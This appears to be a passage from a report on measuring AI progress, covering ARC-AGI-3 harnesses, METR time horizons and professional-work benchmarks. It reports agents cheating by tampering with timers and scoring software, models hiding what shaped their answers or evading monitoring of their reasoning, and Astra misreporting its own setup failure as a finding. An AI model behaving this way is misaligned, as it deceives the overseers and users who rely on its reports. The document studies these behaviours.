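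ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game. The score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with the median for people who completed the level, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a system solved half the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

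Language models scored very low at first, with GPT-5.5 at 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. In July OpenAI traced part of the problem to the harness. Its reasoning models write private reasoning before each move, and the harness discarded it right after the move. The model still had its past moves and some short notes, but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

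ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on unpublished games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's features to keep the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations. The figures in brackets are the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
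| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. A model must solve the game and also guess which of its findings it will need later. Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that keeps its working available, which is closer to how customers use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

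Increasing reasoning effort from low upwards helped a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the other. Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes its thoughts in the notes, which the harness keeps.

Memory may also account for much of the difference between models. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. Strands Agents has an interest in that result, and the verified figure is still ARC Prize's 30.2%. If the claim holds up, an older model already had most of the puzzle-solving ability that Astra's near-perfect score seems to show.

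ARC Prize had expected people to remain better than AI at learning from few actions. But at maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It still cost far more than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

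### Do models collapse on larger puzzles?

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, questioned whether reasoning models reason in a general way. They tested models on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

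The length of the answer may explain part of this. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 moves and twelve need 4,095. A model that writes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the eight-disc puzzle in 77% of attempts and the twelve-disc puzzle in fewer than 2%. Its success rate would appear to collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

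Alex Lawsen published a reply the same month, with an AI model as co-author. It argued that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that models could solve a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program that prints the moves. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat ferries people across under certain rules, had no solution. Lawsen later said that he had written the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was correct. A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated the work and found that models could solve very large river crossings when a solution existed. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages, so output limits did not fully explain the failures.

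The 2026 results are evidence against the broad conclusion that reasoning models fail beyond a modest level of complexity, although they do not come from retesting these puzzles. They do not contradict the narrower finding that a model writing thousands of dependent moves with no tool and no check is likely to make a mistake.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Benchmark questions can leak into training data, and a model credited with solving an open problem may similarly have drawn on an existing solution. In October 2025 OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. So the result was evidence of useful literature search rather than new mathematics.

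This objection largely fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because no accepted proof existed for a model to memorise. It partly applies to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, since developers can train on similar problems even when the test itself is private.

A weaker form of this doubt concerns how much of an argument was new. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. Hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had released results on related equations, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in its coding tool. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI denied this and said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. Building on earlier work is normal in mathematics and still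 takes reasoning, but it affects how large a step the model took by itself.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A model's chain of thought may leave out what determined its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern when explaining their choice. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models by adding hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

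One explanation is the training method, which rewards the right answer but not an accurate account of how the model reached it. The written steps can still be useful even when they leave out an important influence, since Wei and colleagues' test with dots suggests that their content can help produce the answer.

This objection has held up best of the three. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. It attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. A proof that Lean has checked is valid however the model found it, so the objection matters more when someone reads a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer that no software can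 check.

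## Acting on long tasks

Unlike a hard problem, which ends once the model has the answer, a long task requires it to act, check the result and act again, perhaps hundreds of times. An agent does this autonomously if it keeps the same goal throughout, detects failed actions and recovers from them without a person's help. In the coffee errand, when the agent replaces the late parcel on Thursday, it must still take into account that the guest avoids caffeine.

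METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

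### How errors compound

In a long task, as in a chain of reasoning, the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a task has 100 independent steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This difference in accuracy would be hard to see in a test of single steps. Consistent with this, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps required.

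This calculation leaves out recovery. If an agent makes a mistake on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps is

[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]^*n*

An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Repairing half of its mistakes raises this to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many mistakes and repairing none. But on a 1,000-step task, the agent that repairs nine in ten succeeds only 37% of the time. Repairing a fixed share of mistakes makes longer tasks feasible, but the agent still usually fails if the task is long enough.

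In practice the rate varies. An agent can correct a forbidden grind setting at once because the shop returns an error, but it may not discover that it ordered the wrong grind until the parcel arrives, when there is no time left to reorder. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work depends on it. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone. Agents are also poor at noticing their mistakes, as their unchecked work on OSWorld 2.0 showed.

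Mistakes also come in clusters. An agent that forgets about the caffeine will buy the wrong beans, choose the wrong replacement, and then tell the guest something false. Suppose an agent averages one mistake per hundred steps, but its mistakes come in clusters of five. About 82% of its hundred-step runs will contain no mistakes, compared with 37% if the mistakes were independent. The success rate on single steps therefore doesn't reliably predict success on a long task, so researchers have to test whole tasks.

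### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one that takes a human programmer about eight hours. The task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics processor.

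METR measures how long tasks take humans by paying professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, the task length is √(4 × 9), or 6 hours. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

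METR then connects a model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens. The results give a success rate for every task, and METR fits a logistic curve through them:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket equals 2 and the predicted success rate is 50%. The predicted success rate follows a falling S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

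The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, so an agent does not have a 50% chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

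### One model at two success rates

In late 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on an older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record at the time, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

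Those two points determine the curve. They make *b* about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. The odds are 1:1 at 4 hours 49 minutes and 2:3 at 9 hours 38 minutes, a success rate of 40%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, had proposed a simpler model with only one number per agent. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Success then decays as a radioactive substance does:

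*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life *h* is the same as METR's 50% horizon. The reasoning resembles the formula for compounding, but with minutes in place of steps, so a failure in any minute can end the attempt. Under this model the 80% horizon is always *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. For Opus 4.5 that is about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27 minutes.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton with the analysis that changed his mind in February 2026. Hamilton added a second number, *k*:

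*p*(*t*) = 2^[−(*t*/*h*)^*k*]

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every model he examined, usually near 0.6. The table applies all three formulas to Opus 4.5, using 0.6 for *k*.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
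|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% | 85% |
| 1 hour 33 minutes | 66% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% | 6% | 20% |

Assuming a constant rate overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. A falling rate fits better, but it still puts the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained the gap between its two horizons, but the estimate was ordinary, and he says this puzzles him. Noise may be the explanation, as he suggests. Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen, and a curve that only falls cannot fit that pattern.

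People have a *k* of about 0.37, which is lower than that of agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. On a task four times as long as the horizon, the formula gives the person a 31% chance of success and the agent 20%.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling failure rate even if agents did not settle into a task or recover from their mistakes. The analysis can't rule this out, because it compares tasks of different lengths and does not record when in a run the agent went wrong. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Then 29% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 9% of those that reach the eighth hour fail during it, because nearly all of them are on tasks with the longer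 half-life. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that some of the fall comes from such a mixture.

### What the curve leaves unknown about reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure dependable work. He points out that a model that has "broken" METR's chart at 50% still has plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. An employer who has to check every result and redo half of them gets less from an agent than its time horizon suggests.

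METR replies that it cannot measure a 99% horizon well. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown in similar ways, so METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend.

A shared trend would show how fast the 99% horizon grows but not how long it is, and its length is very uncertain. Hamilton found that his formula fits the data almost as well as METR's, but it predicts a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right, although much useful work needs reliability of around 99%.

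### From two seconds to twelve hours

Lee gives these 50% horizons from METR's chart as it stood in April 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR had moved to a larger set of tasks. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of 180 in 35 months, which is one doubling every four to five months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Its first report in 2025 had found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019.

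METR fits an exponential trend because straight-line and hyperbolic growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse, and because it saw no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. It is less clear whether growth has accelerated. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the lower end would put it close to Opus 4.5. Lee argues that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical accident. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at the very edge of the range, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks.

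### The November 2026 update

By then METR needed harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published a new round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development (R&D). According to the rest of its title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

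Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks that software can check, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

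One of the judgement tasks asks a model to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers then score. A good design has to measure something worth knowing, in a way that a model cannot pass by luck or trickery. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem inconsistent, though a design could barely meet a minimum standard and still not be useful. The change over the year is more informative than the count of useful designs, because the count would be zero whether the designs were hopeless or almost useful.

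In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In a separate evaluation before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) gave the model five tasks, including a similar one based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Another was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Speedrun attempts can be compared by their times, while the only standard for the arguments is the opinions of the people who rated them. METR was not paid for the evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

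Weaker performance on the judgement tasks is to be expected from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The size of the weakness is harder to determine, because careful people also disagree about arguments, and a model that departs from their ratings is not always wrong. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Agents with poor judgement can still have a large effect on research when people supply the judgement. A heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

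### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The longest horizon estimates rest on very little data. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them took people eight hours or more, up from 14. The hardest took about 30 hours. Fitting a curve requires some tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

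The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on work that lasts for weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs to do it. For the new long tasks, METR instead estimates how long people would take, but an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the estimates for all the longest tasks were twice the true times, a model near the top of the range could appear one doubling ahead of its real position, or about four months of progress at recent rates.

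Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the group of people METR timed exceedingly small and biased towards METR's peers. METR reports that most of its contractors attended universities ranked among the world's top hundred, which gives some support to the charge of bias. METR thinks its times are probably too long because the contractors start each task with no background, whereas a professional would already know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Counting only successful attempts makes the times shorter, because slow workers who give up are left out of the average.

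If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error in the human times distorts the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. Estimated times make such an error more likely, because METR relies on them most where it has the fewest measured times to compare them with.

### How to count cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring software. An agent told to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR searches for such runs using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR decides how to score them.

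When cheating is common, an agent's measured 50% horizon can depend on how the tester scores it. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 31 long tasks, five of them by cheating. Its success rate is 58% if the tester accepts every pass, 42% if cheating counts as failure, and 50% (13 out of 26) if the tester drops the five tasks. The tasks would then lie below, above or at the agent's 50% horizon, respectively.

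None of the rules is clearly correct. Counting a cheating agent as a success overstates what a user would get, because the agent has not done the work. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have finished honestly if no shortcut had existed. METR's review also depends on people recognising the cheating, which may get harder as agents produce longer and more complicated work. A horizon is easier to interpret when the tester reports it under more than one rule.

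### Tasks cleaner than real work

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of his evidence from METR's own paper. Software scores every task, so there is little room for open-ended goals. No other agents cooperate or compete with the AI. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or carry severe penalties for mistakes. A real version of the coffee errand has a fixed budget, a shop that changes its prices and a guest who may cancel.

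METR accepts most of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no software can score. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it argues that a consistent measure can still show change over time. Witkin goes too far in thinking that we learn almost nothing from the measure, since a programmer with a well-specified job to delegate does learn something from it.

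OpenAI's figures suggest that agents have a much shorter time horizon on OpenAI researchers' work than on METR's test tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to OpenAI's September report, estimates how often agents complete the researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these estimates are right, the agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was less than about four hours in October. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a twelve-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. The models and methods differ, and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

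The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also widening. He finds that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. At a lower success rate, however, OpenAI's figures show that the horizon more than doubled from March to October, since October's agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than March's agents had on tasks half as long. The evidence that agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are improving more slowly on real work.

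Task length explains only part of the difficulty. In OpenAI's breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at launching training, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

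## Doing paid digital work to a professional standard

Most paid work on a computer isn't scored automatically the way METR's tasks are. Suppose the owner of the coffee shop pays a freelance designer for a new printed menu. She asks for something like the old one but fresher, and attaches a photograph, a spreadsheet of prices and a long chain of emails. A test task would usually state every requirement, but the designer has to work out what "fresher" means. One email changes the price of decaf. In another, the owner's business partner asks for cakes on the front page, and the owner hasn't replied. No program can tell whether the finished menu is good enough. The owner can't use a menu that is only mostly right, so she has to accept all of it or send it back.

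### One menu scored three ways

Now suppose an agent does the same job, and three sets of people judge the result.

Under a preference measure, experts compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. For example, if two of three designers prefer the agent's menu to the freelancer's, the agent wins.

Under client acceptance, the work passes if a paying client would accept the whole result. The menu passes because the owner likes it and pays for it.

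The strictest measure counts only work that people can use without repair. A menu design fails, for example, if the printer sends the file back because the text runs too close to the edge of the page and someone has to redo the layout.

The designers only had to say which menu was better, and the freelancer's may also have had faults. The owner judged what she could see on her screen, and only the printer tried to use the file. Conversely, a dull menu with the right prices and margins might lose to the freelancer's but need no repair.

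Many benchmarks instead use a rubric, a list of requirements that graders check one by one, and give partial credit as OSWorld 2.0 does. If the margin is one of ten requirements and the agent's menu fails only that one, the menu scores 90%. A small rise in such a score can mean many more finished jobs. If each job has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes 36% of jobs. Raising that rate to 99% increases the share of finished jobs to 82%.

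### Epoch's test on its own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

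Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a fuller description of an October round of such a test, which used six earlier models. The round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

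Epoch graded the AI systems' work against rubrics listing what it would require from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to AI only if the AI met every requirement, and it would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

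The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, but it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed too much information into its chart, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements may not mean overcoming 65% of the difficulty. A model can earn points for identifying promising research directions and then fail to turn them into a workable experiment.

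A clear goal seems to matter more than the size of the job. Hindustan Times reports that an Anthropic engineer, as an experiment, asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Anthropic says the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. This is a single success reported by the company that sells the model. But an agent can check on its own whether a computer starts, and it can't do the same for whether a chart suits Epoch's readers.

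Epoch's average understates progress in one respect, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adding the task back with a score of 100% would raise Fable 5.1's average only from 65% to about 68%, but the model would then pass one task in twelve instead of none. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time a set of his own tasks, and the agents failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes his method as subjective evaluation on realistic tasks, and argues for more of it because benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks.

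Epoch's staff know what Epoch needs, so their verdict is a good measure of whether Epoch could use the work. Their verdict is much weaker evidence about other employers, since 11 tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed it together (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its 240 freelance projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each comes with the client's brief and files, and the finished work of a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as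 the professional's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which matched the professional on about 38 projects. Fable 5 is two updates behind Fable 5.2, so the best current rate may be higher.

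Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better harnesses, and it is hard to separate their effect from improvement in the models themselves. The newer models could operate more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the work against the brief and sending it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more.

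Most of the work still fell short of a professional standard. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but when evaluators examined it closely, the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

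The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The judge matched the human pass rate on older models because its developers had tuned it to do so. It was far too lenient on newer ones, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. According to the Center for AI Safety, judging a project takes the same skill with professional software that agents lack, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults in an AI worker's projects. Automatic scores for professional work may therefore be least accurate for the newest models.

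METR's time horizon doesn't apply to this work, because agents' success on the freelance projects didn't fall as the human working time rose. Current models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. For an employer with varied jobs, the kind of job is a better guide to whether an agent will succeed than how long the job takes a person.

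### Documents compared with a professional's

At almost the same time, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reached a far more favourable result, concluding that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), professionals averaging more than 14 years of experience wrote and checked 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220. The models had to produce work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, often from files supplied with the request.

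Experts compared each result with a professional's without knowing which was which, and rated it better, as good or worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. OpenAI's own models went from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year. OpenAI designed the test, but a competitor's model did best, so bias towards OpenAI's own products is unlikely to explain the top result.

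GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differed more in the jobs they set than in their rules for success. Both compared the agent's work with a professional's and could count a tie, so the rules can't explain most of the difference in results. GDPval gave the model the brief, the data and the format, while a freelance project might require an agent to edit video or build a 3D model in specialised software. Transformer noted that models did less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client wants. GDPval's version of the menu job would already include the new decaf price and a decision about the cakes.

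Experts also disagree about quality. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of tasks. A model can therefore win nearly half its comparisons while some experts still find its work unacceptable.

OpenAI now has a harder internal version of GDPval, called GDPval v2, based on longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. The gain doesn't show how often either model matches a professional.

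### Professional tasks with partial credit

Agents' Last Exam tests professional assignments that take several steps. In September OpenAI published scores for its own models and Anthropic's on this test and on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 26.9% |
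| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 41.4% |

From Sol to Astra, scores rose by about six points on Agents' Last Exam and more than doubled on AutomationBench. Partial credit may explain part of this difference. If every model earns the easy points, their scores will be close even when one model finishes many more jobs. Newer models have passed 50% on AutomationBench.

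In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained another 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. If the scoring had not changed since September, Astra would be at about 64.5% and Fable at about 59%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that these are partial-credit scores, and that Astra's covers 122 tasks and Fable's 113. The leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model had worked on them. Full marks on those nine would have raised Fable only to about 62%, so the exclusion can't explain Astra's lead.

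OpenAI's claim that Astra did this at 5% of Fable's cost is less informative. OpenAI compared Astra at a high setting with Fable at its maximum setting, which can cost far more for little extra quality.

Agents complete entire tasks much less often. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, on which agents completed about one task in four. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that models scored below 25% on it, across more than 50 industries. The benchmark appears to be Agents' Last Exam. If so, the higher scores from OpenAI reflect both newer models and partial credit. Yiyou Sun, one of the exam's core authors, said the team had created it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

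Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, shows how much the scoring rule matters. It has 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, and the necessary facts are spread over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. It cost more than $31 per task, or over $1,000 for each task it fully completed. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources, such as a spreadsheet price that a later email had changed. Clients have more trouble finding these subtler errors, so checking a strong model's work can take longer than its quality would suggest.

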